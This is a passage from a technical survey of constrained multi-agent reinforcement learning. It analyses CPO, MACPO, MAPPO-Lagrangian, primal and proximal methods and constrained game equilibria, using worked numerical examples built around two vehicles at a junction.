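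If the two policies are similar, they visit similar states, and the error is small. Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$V^c(\pi') \le V^c(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}[A^c_\pi(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big].$$

Here $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage of $\pi'$ in any state. A matching lower bound holds for reward.

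An agent that kept the whole right-hand side within budget would never break the constraint, provided it started with a feasible policy. It would also hardly move, because the last term is very large when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) therefore drops that term and limits the size of the step directly:

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}[A^r_\pi(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^c(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A^c_\pi(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le \alpha, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta.$$

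The last condition defines the *trust region*. $\bar D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over visited states. With $\delta = 0.005$, an agent that chooses an action half the time may raise that probability to about 55%.

Dropping the term weakens the guarantee. After one CPO update, the expected cost is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

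With $\delta = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is $990\,\epsilon_c$. If an unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.1. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the surrogate is sensible to optimise and that smaller steps are safer. Researchers still build on the update, as in the single-agent *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

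### Agents that update in turn

A policy change that helps when one agent makes it alone may hurt when other agents change their policies at the same time. Suppose vehicle 1 at the junction goes fast with probability 0.3 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.4, which gives the pair a reward of 2.66. If the other vehicle's policy stays fixed, vehicle 1 can raise the reward by going fast more often, and vehicle 2 can raise it by going fast less often. If both change their probabilities by 0.3 at once, to 0.6 and 0.1, the reward falls to 2.48. If vehicle 1 changes its policy first, the reward rises to 2.72. Vehicle 2 then does better by going fast more often too, and raising its probability to 0.7 increases the reward to 2.96.

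Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, therefore have the agents update one after another, in a random order each round. Their algorithm, MACPO, is for cooperative agents, and a journal later published a version of the paper. It rests on a decomposition of the reward advantage of a joint action:

$$A(s, a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A^{h}(s, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}, a_h).$$

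Each term on the right is what agent $h$'s action adds, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of those after it. The identity always holds because each term is the difference between two expected values, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum.

For instance, if both vehicles go fast half the time, they earn a reward of 2.75. If vehicle 1 goes fast, the reward rises to 3, an advantage of 0.25. If vehicle 2 then goes fast as well, the reward rises to 4, an advantage of 1. These advantages sum to the total gain, $4 - 2.75 = 1.25$. Adding what each vehicle would gain alone gives only 0.5.

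Each agent maximises its own term minus a penalty for the size of its policy change, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. An agent can always get zero by keeping its old policy, so the maximum is never negative and the team's reward cannot fall.

For the constraints, Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs. The cost function may depend on the state and on that agent's own action, so others affect it only by changing which states come next. Their bound for agent $i$ is

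$$V^{c_i}(\bar\pi) \le V^{c_i}(\pi) + L^{c_i}(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{KL}(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^{c_i}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L^{c_i}$ is the surrogate for agent $i$'s cost and depends only on agent $i$'s new policy $\bar\pi_i$. $D^{\max}_{KL}$ is the maximum KL divergence over states. On its turn, each agent must keep the bound on its own cost within its budget. It must also change its policy little enough that the bounds on the other agents' costs stay within their budgets.

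According to the theorem, if the agents follow this procedure exactly, the reward never falls from one round to the next and every joint policy satisfies every constraint. The theorem requires a feasible starting policy, although a comment in the algorithm allows unsafe ones. If an agent starts above its constraint limit, the formula for the permitted step gives a negative number, so no policy qualifies.

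### An error in the cost bound

The cost bound printed in 2021 appears to be wrong. The proof uses a result about the cost advantage of the *joint* action but substitutes agent $i$'s own advantage, which averages over the other agents' old policies. $L^{c_i}$ therefore omits the effect on agent $i$'s cost when another agent changes its policy. The KL term is supposed to compensate for this, but it can be too small when the policy change is small, because it shrinks quadratically with the size of the change while the effect on cost shrinks only linearly.

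The junction fits the model if the cost is charged in the state "collided". Suppose vehicle 2 is a motorcycle whose rider alone bears the cost. With a discount factor of 0.5, a collision one step later counts half, so the expected cost is $0.1\,xy$, and a budget of 0.05 still means $xy \le 1/2$. The rider always goes fast and the driver does so with probability 0.49, which gives a cost of 0.049. The rider's remaining budget is 0.001 and $\nu$ is 0.392, so the procedure lets the driver's policy change by a KL divergence of up to $0.001/0.392 \approx 0.0026$. The driver earns more by going fast, so it raises its probability of doing so to 0.525, which is within this limit. The rider's expected cost becomes 0.0525, which breaks the constraint even though the starting policy was feasible and both agents followed the procedure.

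A similar thing happens when agents share a cost, because each of them can use up the same remaining budget. In the original junction, if each vehicle goes fast with probability 0.69, the expected cost is 0.095. Each calculates that it could raise its probability to 0.724 and keep the cost just within the limit of 0.1 if the other stayed at 0.69. If both do this, the expected cost is 0.105.

The solution is to treat costs like rewards by decomposing the joint cost advantage and having each agent calculate its effect on every budget from the policies that earlier agents have just adopted. Vehicle 2 would then stay at 0.69 because its calculation would show that vehicle 1 had used up the budget.

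### From the theorem to a working algorithm

Even with a repaired bound, the theorem would not cover the algorithm that people run. Neural-network policies for robots have continuous states, and nobody can find the largest KL divergence over all of them. MACPO makes several substitutions:

| The theorem assumes | MACPO uses |
|---|---|
| KL divergence in the worst state | average KL divergence over sampled states |
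| a cost constraint that includes the penalty for policy changes | the same constraint without the penalty |
| a step limit recalculated to protect every other agent's budget | a fixed limit, 0.0065 in the MuJoCo tasks below |
| exact advantages | estimates from neural networks trained on samples |
| an exact solution of each agent's problem | a linear approximation and a line search |

Each substitution alone is enough to void the guarantee. *SafeDiSTL* makes the same point about sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches.

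For one constraint, the approximate problem is to choose a change $\Delta\theta$ in the agent's network parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad d + b^\top\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, $d$ is the current cost minus the budget, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form $\Delta\theta = H^{-1}(g - v\,b)/\lambda$. The multiplier $v$ is the price of cost, but the agent solves for it afresh in every round. In a primal-dual algorithm, by contrast, the price builds up over many rounds and may remain high long after the violation has ended.

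The agent then tries the full step and shortens it until the sampled reward improves and the sampled cost is within budget. If no step satisfies the constraint, it takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers cost as fast as the trust region permits:

$$\Delta\theta = -\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b,$$

with a factor $\beta$ of at most 1 that the line search chooses. Single-agent CPO has the same need. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), which applies CPO to fault detection, explains that the approximations can produce infeasible policies and so make a recovery strategy necessary.

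Gu and colleagues say that an agent can easily recover a feasible policy because the steps are small, but small steps also make recovery slow. If both vehicles at the junction go fast with probability 0.9, their expected cost is 0.162. With $\delta = 0.0065$ and full recovery steps, this probability falls to 0.87, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.69, so they are over budget for four more rounds and within it on the fifth. An agent that must stay within budget throughout learning needs a different kind of method, which is the subject of safe exploration.

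### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The same paper introduces a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which still updates the agents one after another but subtracts the weighted cost advantage from the reward advantage, as a primal-dual method would. It also replaces the trust region with *clipping*. Once an action's new probability is more than 20% above or below its old one, a further change in the same direction does not increase the agent's objective. The algorithm therefore needs only ordinary gradients and avoids the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters.

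*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian is easy to implement and takes less computing time than MACPO on most of the difficult tasks, but doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met. Gu and colleagues explain that each agent takes only five gradient steps per round, which can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

The paper doesn't make clear how the multiplier behaves. The printed pseudocode resets it to zero before each agent's update, and five steps at the stated learning rate of 0.001 would change it very little. The list of settings includes a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which may be the real starting value. If so, the tested algorithm was close to one with a fixed penalty.

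### Updates without a multiplier

In their paper on the duality gap, Chen and colleagues propose a *primal* algorithm, so called because it works on the policy alone and has no multiplier. It extends a single-agent method called CRPO. In each round:

1. The agents estimate the expected cost of their current joint policy for each constraint, checking the constraints in random order, and stop at the first one that exceeds its budget by more than a tolerance $\tau$.
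2. If they find such a constraint, the round's goal is to reduce that cost. Otherwise it is to raise the reward.
3. Every agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by $\exp(\eta\, Q^m(s,a_m))$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. $Q^m$ is the value of agent $m$'s action for the round's goal, averaged over what the others do, and $\eta$ is a step size.

In step 3, all the agents simultaneously make a *natural policy gradient* update, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities rather than on the parameters. At the end, the algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from the rounds in which it found no constraint violation.

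At the junction, a vehicle in a reward round multiplies its odds of going fast by $e^{\eta(3y-1)}$, where $y$ is its partner's probability of going fast. In a cost round it multiplies them by $e^{-0.2\eta y}$. If both vehicles start with a probability of 0.5, their probabilities rise until they reach the budget and then hover around 0.707, the value under the best product policy. A primal-dual algorithm would keep switching between "both fast" and "both slow".

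After $T$ rounds with $n$ agents, Chen and colleagues bound the expected shortfall in reward by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{T(1-\gamma)^5}} + \frac{\zeta_0}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and the constraint violation by the same expression with the largest $\zeta_k$ among the constraints in place of $\zeta_0$. The first term shrinks as the agents learn, but the second doesn't. It contains the *advantage gap*

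$$\zeta_k = \sup_{s,a,\pi}\Big|A_k(\pi;s,a) - \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_k^m(\pi;s,a_m)\Big|,$$

with $k=0$ for the reward. This is the most that the advantage of a joint action can differ from the sum of what each agent's action would achieve alone. In the earlier example of two vehicles that go fast half the time, the first number was 1.25 and the second 0.5. (MACPO's decomposition has no such error, because each agent there takes account of the actions before its own.)

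Chen and colleagues prove that $\zeta_k$ is zero if and only if the value function *factorises*, meaning that the value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. The value function always factorises when there is only one agent, and their rate then improves on CRPO's by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|(1-\gamma)}$ for large numbers of states $|\mathcal S|$ and actions $|\mathcal A|$. Ignoring the gaps, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^5$ for their primal-dual algorithm.

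The junction's value function does not factorise, because the reward contains the term $3xy$ and the cost contains $0.2\,xy$. The cost's advantage gap is 0.2, and with the constant from the proof, the theorem allows a lasting violation of 0.4. No policy at the junction can exceed the budget by more than 0.1, so the guarantee rules out no policy, even though the algorithm does well there.

In one-step games, the theorem doesn't cover any problems in which the duality gap makes the primal-dual method fail. If the reward and all the costs are sums of terms for single agents, the duality gap is zero, for the same reason as with the buildings on a shared grid.

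One clear benefit of the primal algorithm is that each round it can output has passed the test on its own, so a safe round can't offset an unsafe one. The designer can choose a strict tolerance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any round will pass unless the tolerance is large enough to include the advantage gap.

### Two games with opposite winners

Chen and colleagues construct two games to compare the two approaches. Each game has one state, two agents that each choose between actions 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 1/2. Let $p$ and $q$ be the agents' probabilities of choosing action 0.

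In the first game, the agents earn a reward whenever they match. One constraint requires them to choose 0 together often enough, and the other requires the same for 1:

$$\max\ 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18.$$

The best product policies are $p=q=1/4$ and $p=q=3/4$, with a reward of 1.25. For any multipliers, a primal-dual algorithm's best response is for both agents always to choose 0 or both always to choose 1. Each response completely violates one constraint, so every round is infeasible. If the step size $\eta$ is at most 0.001 and the agents start in a certain region around $p=q=1/4$, the primal algorithm converges to within $14\eta$ of that solution and eventually stays feasible. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance slightly below zero so that the agents aim for a small surplus. In their simulations with $\eta = 0.001$,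 the policies were feasible after 2,500 rounds.

The second game rewards only the joint choice of 0, and has one constraint, which requires the agents to match at least 90% of the time:

$$\max\ 2pq \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge 1.8.$$

The best policy is for both agents always to choose 0. It is the best response for every multiplier, so the primal-dual algorithm finds it in one round. The primal algorithm fails if the agents start with $p + q = 1$. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, for example, the first agent chooses 0 more often to match the second, while the second chooses 0 less often to match the first. Their probabilities move towards 0.5, always add up to 1, and never satisfy the constraint.

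The first failure is more serious because the primal-dual algorithm fails from every starting point, whereas in the second game the primal algorithm gets stuck only if the agents start exactly on the line $p+q=1$. If $p+q$ is slightly above 1, they reach the optimum. If it is slightly below, they settle with $p$ and $q$ near 0.05, which is feasible but earns about 0.006 instead of 2. After a bad start, the agents may therefore miss nearly all the available reward even though they violate no constraint.

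Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a four-by-four grid, where two agents must reach the same target without colliding. The duality gap is zero in this task. The primal-dual algorithm found the optimal routes within three iterations and the primal algorithm within 70, while an earlier primal-dual method that takes small gradient steps got stuck at a worse solution. When the researchers loosened the safety threshold slightly, the duality gap became positive, and the cost of all three algorithms became less stable and occasionally exceeded the limit. The algorithms were given the true dynamics, so these tests don't measure how well they cope with estimation errors.

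### Robots with several controllers

Most experimental comparisons use two benchmark suites that Gu and colleagues released with MACPO. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, named after its physics simulator, each agent controls different joints of one simulated robot. In "Ant 2×4", for example, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. The other suite, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, divides control of robot arms in the same way.

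| Task | An unsafe step, at a cost of 1 | Cost limit for MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | less than 1.8 m from a wall, or toppled over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | the same | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | less than 9 m from a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two-arm peg in hole | peg in a forbidden area | 30 |

A MuJoCo episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 0.2 allows almost no unsafe steps. The cost in these tasks depends on the position of the robot's body, which all the agents move together. With a shared cost like this, MACPO's separate checks can let agents use the same budget twice.

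The 2021 experiments compared the two new algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with three that ignore costs: MAPPO; IPPO, in which agents learn independently; and HAPPO, in which they update in turn. Over five training runs per task, both new algorithms brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while the other three heavily violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally achieved higher reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also achieved higher reward than MAPPO. HAPPO had the highest or joint-highest reward on every task. Gu and colleagues attributed the more stable fall in MACPO's costs to its hard constraints.

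A newer comparison partly reverses these findings. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) introduces CA-MAMBA, whose agents learn a model of the dynamics and train inside it, so they need less experience of the real task. The paper compares CA-MAMBA after one million environment interactions against MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian after one million and ten million. The table gives the results under tight cost limits.

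| Task | Cost limit | MACPO, 10 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million | CA-MAMBA, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | 0.2 | over the limit | within it, reward 1549 | over the limit |
| Ant 4×2 | 1.0 | over the limit | within it, reward 1723 | over the limit |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | 5.0 | within it, reward 1317 | within it, reward 1138 | within it, reward 1481 |

After ten million interactions, the soft-penalty algorithm met all three limits, while the algorithm designed to enforce hard constraints met only one. The shared-budget error could be part of the reason, but nobody has tested that.

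Low costs early in training can also be misleading. A robot that barely moves stays safe without having learned anything about safety, so a cost figure means little without the corresponding reward. After one million interactions, MACPO was within all three cost limits and MAPPO-Lagrangian within two, but both earned very little reward because the robots were still moving slowly. On one task, MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 439 after one million interactions to 1,580 after ten million, and its cost rose from 0.1 to 1.4.

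CA-MAMBA's mean cost of 4.6 on HalfCheetah is impressive for a tenth of the data, but its learned model did not make it reliably safe. It missed both tight Ant limits and exceeded a looser limit on Ant 2×4 between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions. Small differences in reward shouldn't count for much, because some baseline figures come from only two or three training runs and the HalfCheetah result uses one of several multiplier learning rates tested in the paper.

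### Disturbed observations

All these tests measure safety under the conditions in which the agents trained. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied what happens when an attacker slightly alters what a few trained agents observe. Across several tasks and algorithms, the agents' safety costs rose substantially while their reward stayed about the same, so an operator who monitored only the reward would not notice the attack.

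For example, if a faulty sensor made both vehicles at the junction go fast too often, collisions and reward would both rise.

The other agents can partly compensate, for instance by slowing down when a partner behaves dangerously. Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that takes this response into account when choosing its disturbances. They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost. The bound grows with the square of the number of affected agents but only linearly with the size of the disturbance. This suggests that small errors in many agents' sensors may do more harm than a large error in one, although an upper bound can't establish that. Their attacker knows the agents' algorithms and sees the full state of the environment, so the results describe a worst case rather than ordinary sensor noise.

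## Learning when interests conflict

The team algorithms described so far rely on all agents sharing the same reward. When rewards differ, each agent tries to maximize its own, and learning has to reach an equilibrium as well as keep costs within budget. What learning can achieve depends on how much the agents' interests conflict and on what they can observe about one another.

### Rivals who share a budget

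Ding and colleagues study the game described earlier, in which two players with opposed interests and separate unknown dynamics share one budget. For example, two courier firms might compete for the same customers while their vans charge from one power supply. One player tries to minimise a payoff that depends on what both do, and the other tries to maximise it. During an episode of $L$ steps, each player sees only its own state. Afterwards, both learn that episode's payoff function, which may be completely different in the next episode.

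An ordinary Lagrange multiplier doesn't work here. If the game adds $\lambda$ times the violation to the payoff, the minimiser has a reason to cut its costs, but the maximiser earns more by breaking the budget. With $\lambda = 5$, each extra unit of power would add 5 to the maximiser's total. Ding and colleagues therefore give the two players penalties with opposite signs:

$$\langle q_1 q_2, r\rangle + \lambda \langle q_1, g\rangle - \lambda \langle q_2, h\rangle.$$

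The first term is the expected payoff, and the other two are the players' expected costs, computed from their occupancy measures $q_1$ and $q_2$. Each player is now penalized for using more of the budget, and the penalty rate is the same for both, as in a variational equilibrium.

Each episode then goes as follows:

1. Each player changes its occupancy measure a little to improve its penalised payoff, using the functions from the last episode. It may pick any occupancy measure that is possible under some dynamics in its confidence set.
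2. The multiplier changes by the estimated violation, $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \langle q_1, g\rangle + \langle q_2, h\rangle - b\}$.
3. The players convert their occupancy measures into policies, play the episode and count which transitions occur.
4. When a player has doubled its number of visits to some state and action, it recomputes its confidence set.

The confidence sets start out very loose. Suppose a player has two actions and ten states, arranged in layers of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and plays a million episodes with $\delta = 0.05$. After 100 visits to a state and action with four possible next states, the set still contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most about 1.3, when the largest possible difference between two distributions is 2. After 10,000 visits, this limit falls to about 0.13.

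The theorem bounds both regret and constraint violation after $T$ episodes by

$$\big(|X| + |Y|\big)\, L\, \sqrt{T\,(|A| + |B|)},$$

up to constants and logarithms, where $X$ and $Y$ are the players' state spaces and $A$ and $B$ their action sets. If both players are like the one just described, this is $120\sqrt{T}$, or an average of 0.12 per episode after a million episodes. The theorem needs a joint policy that keeps the budget with room to spare, but it doesn't need each player to have such a policy whatever the other does.

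The square root in the violation bound comes partly from the multiplier $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises by at least the estimated violation in each episode, the total estimated violation can't exceed the final value of $\lambda$. But the algorithm multiplies the payoff by $V = L\sqrt{T}$ before adding the penalties, so the penalties' weight relative to the payoff is only $\lambda/V$. If the right weight is 5 and $L = 3$, $\lambda$ has to reach 1,500 when $T$ is 10,000, and 15,000 when $T$ is a million. The players build up roughly that much violation on the way, an average of 0.15 per episode in the shorter run and 0.015 in the longer one. Errors in the estimated dynamics add another term of the same order.

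The regret here is a lenient measure because it evaluates each player's policy against the opponent's equilibrium policy rather than the one the opponent actually played. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the equilibrium policy is to choose all three moves equally often, and every policy does equally well against it, so two players who always choose rock would have zero regret. The bound on violation is also lenient, since it uses the weak measure.

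The players also have to share a lot of information for rivals. Each player's update uses the other's last occupancy measure, and the multiplier depends on both players' costs. An organiser could run the calculations for them, but a firm that wanted to hide its plans couldn't take part. The guarantee assumes that both players follow the algorithm.

The junction doesn't fit this model even if the vehicles' rewards are opposed. The model splits the cost into one part for each player, but a collision happens only when both vehicles go fast at once.

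### Games with arbitrary rewards

In general-sum games, learners can aim for a correlated equilibrium, as in the 2022 paper by Chen, Ma and Zhou. Their primal-dual algorithm holds the multipliers fixed while the agents look for a correlated equilibrium of the game with penalised rewards, then adjusts the multipliers according to the costs. Because the agents share a signal, they can mix policies from different rounds, which independent agents can't do.

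An advantage of the sample bound quoted earlier, $H^9SA^2/\varepsilon^4$, is that $A$ is the largest number of actions available to any single agent. Ten vehicles with two speeds each therefore give $A = 2$, not 1,024. The bound scales much worse with the episode length $H$, since doubling $H$ multiplies it by 512.

Hakami and Dehghan had used a similar structure in 2014, with a separate multiplier for each agent. For fixed multipliers, the agents' value estimates and policies approach a correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. The multipliers change more slowly, until each agent's Lagrangian reaches a saddle point. This result describes long-run behaviour, and Ding and colleagues point out that such work didn't fully address exploration or how much data the agents need.

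Agents can still coordinate over time without a shared signal. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das and colleagues (2025) have the agents repeatedly solve the penalised game for the current multiplier, simulate rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps, and update the multiplier from the simulated costs. The output is the whole sequence of solutions, which they show is a *nonstationary* Nash solution of the constrained game, meaning that the agents' policies change over time.

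The junction shows why a sequence can succeed where a single policy fails. "Both fast" is an equilibrium of the penalised game as long as $\lambda$ is at most 10. If the vehicles choose it whenever it is an equilibrium, the multiplier rises above 10, the vehicles go slow, the multiplier falls back, and they go fast again. From then on they alternate, with an average cost of 0.1 and an average reward of 3.5. Neither vehicle gains by deviating from this pattern, because a mismatch gives a reward of only 2. A product policy that stays the same from one crossing to the next earns at most 3.09.

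The result depends on how the vehicles choose among equilibria. "Both slow" is an equilibrium for every multiplier, and if the solver always returns it, the vehicles earn 3 forever. Each penalised game can also be hard to solve when the agents' interests differ. Because an alternating policy stays within the budget only on average, it is better suited to energy limits, which Das and colleagues mention as an application, than to collisions.

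### Potential games without taking turns

In a potential game, agents can reach an equilibrium by improving their policies one at a time, but someone has to organise the turns. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, wanted an algorithm that all agents can run at once. Each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a shared cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

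A primal-dual algorithm would work within these information limits, because each agent could subtract the penalty from its own reward. But the duality gap is an obstacle to this approach, and Alatur and colleagues also showed that solving the dual problem may not yield a feasible Nash policy even in a potential game with no gap.

Jordan and colleagues instead use a *proximal* method, which solves a series of easier problems, each centred on the current joint policy $\pi^{(t)}$. Written for an objective to be maximised, the next policy solves

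$$\max_{\pi}\ \Phi(\pi) - \frac{\|\pi - \pi^{(t)}\|^2}{2\eta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^c(\pi) + \frac{\|\pi - \pi^{(t)}\|^2}{2\eta} + \beta \le \alpha.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\beta$ is a small safety margin. The squared distance penalizes large changes and also counts against the budget. If $\eta$ is small enough, the squared distance outweighs the curvature that makes the original problem hard, so each of these smaller problems has a single solution that gradient steps can find. That solution stays within the budget by at least $\beta$.

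With $\eta = 1/6$, distance measured in $x$ and $y$, and no margin, the exact updates at the junction raise each vehicle's probability of going fast from 0.5 to 0.575, then 0.633, then 0.673. The probability keeps rising towards 0.707, its value under the best product policy, and the policies never exceed the budget.

The method needs a starting policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, but an obviously safe policy can be a poor choice. For example, if both vehicles start by always going slow, they are already at an equilibrium and would never leave it.

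### What an agent can learn from its own payoff

An agent can solve each smaller problem without knowing the potential. By the definition of a potential game, the potential and the agent's own value have the same gradient with respect to that agent's policy, so the agent can estimate this gradient from its own rewards.

Suppose both vehicles go fast half the time. Vehicle 1 multiplies its reward by 2 after going fast and by $-2$ after going slow. The four equally likely outcomes give 8, 4, $-6$ and $-4$, which average 0.5. This is the correct slope, $3y - 1$, and vehicle 1 can estimate it without knowing $y$. Single estimates are very noisy, ranging from $-6$ to 8. They get noisier as an action becomes rarer, because the size of an action's multiplier is 1 divided by its probability. The agents therefore keep a minimum probability on every action.

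The agents then take many small steps. If the estimated cost is within the limit plus a tolerance, each agent follows the gradient of its own reward; otherwise, it follows the gradient of the cost. In both cases, it also moves back slightly towards its policy at the start of the round. The tolerance shrinks over the steps. The agents check the plain cost rather than the version with the squared distance, because the distance depends on everyone's policy.

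With exact gradients, the agents need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps before at least one of their policies is a constrained $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. With sampled gradients, they need about $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples, and the result holds in expectation. The exponent is the sum of three parts: $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps in each round and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes to check the cost at each step. Jordan and colleagues compare this with earlier results for potential games:

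| | Agents take turns | Agents learn independently |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ |
| Shared constraint | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ |

A cited independent method without constraints needs only $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the constrained bound by 32 if agents take turns and by 128 if they don't. Nobody knows whether constraints make such large bounds unavoidable.

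The bound also depends on slack, although its stated form doesn't show this. From any policy strictly within the budget, the agents must be able to find another whose slack is at least $\zeta$ after subtracting a term for the distance between the two policies. At the junction with $\eta = 1/6$, $\zeta$ is only about 0.003. Going slow leaves a slack of 0.1, but the distance term removes most of it because "both slow" is so far from the policies near the limit.

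The agents are also not fully independent. At the end of each round, each agent picks one of its recent policies at random, and the proof requires them all to pick the policy from the same step. They also have to run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge is a form of implicit coordination. Every agent must also be able to tell whether the joint policy meets the constraint, which is why they must all have the same cost. In the version of the junction with a motorcycle, the rider's cost is three times the driver's. After rescaling to a common cost, the rider's budget is 0.033 and the driver's is 0.1. They could both use the smaller budget, but the rider would first have to tell the driver what it is.

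Jordan and colleagues ran two small simulations. In the first, each factory in a group of two, four or eight chooses between clean production, which earns 2, and dirty production, which earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4 in that state. To guarantee a minimum output, the constraint limits clean production. Each clean choice counts as 1, and the expected total may not exceed 12. In the second, small energy producers decide how much to sell, and their expected total may not exceed 16 units. In both simulations, the learners converged and met the constraint approximately or on average.

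Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's work on generalised Nash equilibria covers learning from payoffs in one-shot games where each agent picks a number, such as an amount of power to buy. Each agent varies its number at random and uses the payoffs to infer whether to raise or lower it, while an additional player adjusts the multiplier. Their convergence result relies on assumptions that make the variational equilibrium unique. It therefore doesn't cover the junction, but where the assumptions hold, they determine which equilibrium the agents approach.

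### Sleeping experts

Maddux and Kamgarpour make no assumption about how the other agents learn. In each round of their repeated game, an agent observes the context, acts, and then sees the others' actions and noisy measurements of its own reward and constraint functions. An action is feasible if the agent's constraint functions are zero or negative for that action in the current context.

The agent uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model for unknown functions, to extend these measurements to actions it hasn't tried. The model gives each action an estimated constraint value and a margin of error, which is smaller near actions the agent has already tried. The agent permits an action if its lowest plausible value is at most zero. For example, suppose a thermostat's constraint value is the number of degrees by which a room strays outside its comfort range at night:

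| Setting | Estimated value | Margin | Lowest plausible value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no |

B and C have the same estimate, but the agent permits B because its estimate of B is less certain. If B really is too cold, the agent will rule it out after a few tries have reduced its margin.

This gives the agent a list of permitted actions that changes from round to round. Maddux and Kamgarpour noticed that this has the same structure as the older *sleeping experts* problem, in which a decision-maker follows one expert's advice per round, but some experts are unavailable, or "asleep". Here, the experts are actions, and the ones that seem infeasible are asleep. The agent can therefore use an existing algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, which favours actions that, in the rounds when they were awake, would have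 earned more than the agent's average choice.

That algorithm requires the reward each action would have earned, but the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. The agent estimates the rest optimistically, using the highest plausible reward of each action given the other agents' actions, so it has to observe those actions.

Regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ if the reward and constraint functions are smooth enough. With finitely many contexts, they grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor that measures how much there is to learn about the functions. With a continuous range of contexts described by $d$ numbers, part of the regret grows as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ if the context is a single number, such as the outdoor temperature. If all agents use the algorithm, their record of play approaches a constrained version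 of coarse correlated equilibrium.

### The price of optimism

The violation bound has a short proof. Let $g(a)$ be an action's true constraint value and $w_t(a)$ its margin in round $t$. If the true value is within the margin of the estimate, it is at most $2w_t(a)$ above the lowest plausible value. The agent only takes actions whose lowest plausible value is at most zero, so

$$g(a_t) \le 2\,w_t(a_t).$$

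An action can therefore break the constraint badly only while the agent is very unsure about it. Taking the action provides a new measurement, which shrinks the margin for that action and for similar ones. The total violation, in which safe rounds don't offset unsafe ones, is at most twice the sum of these margins, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

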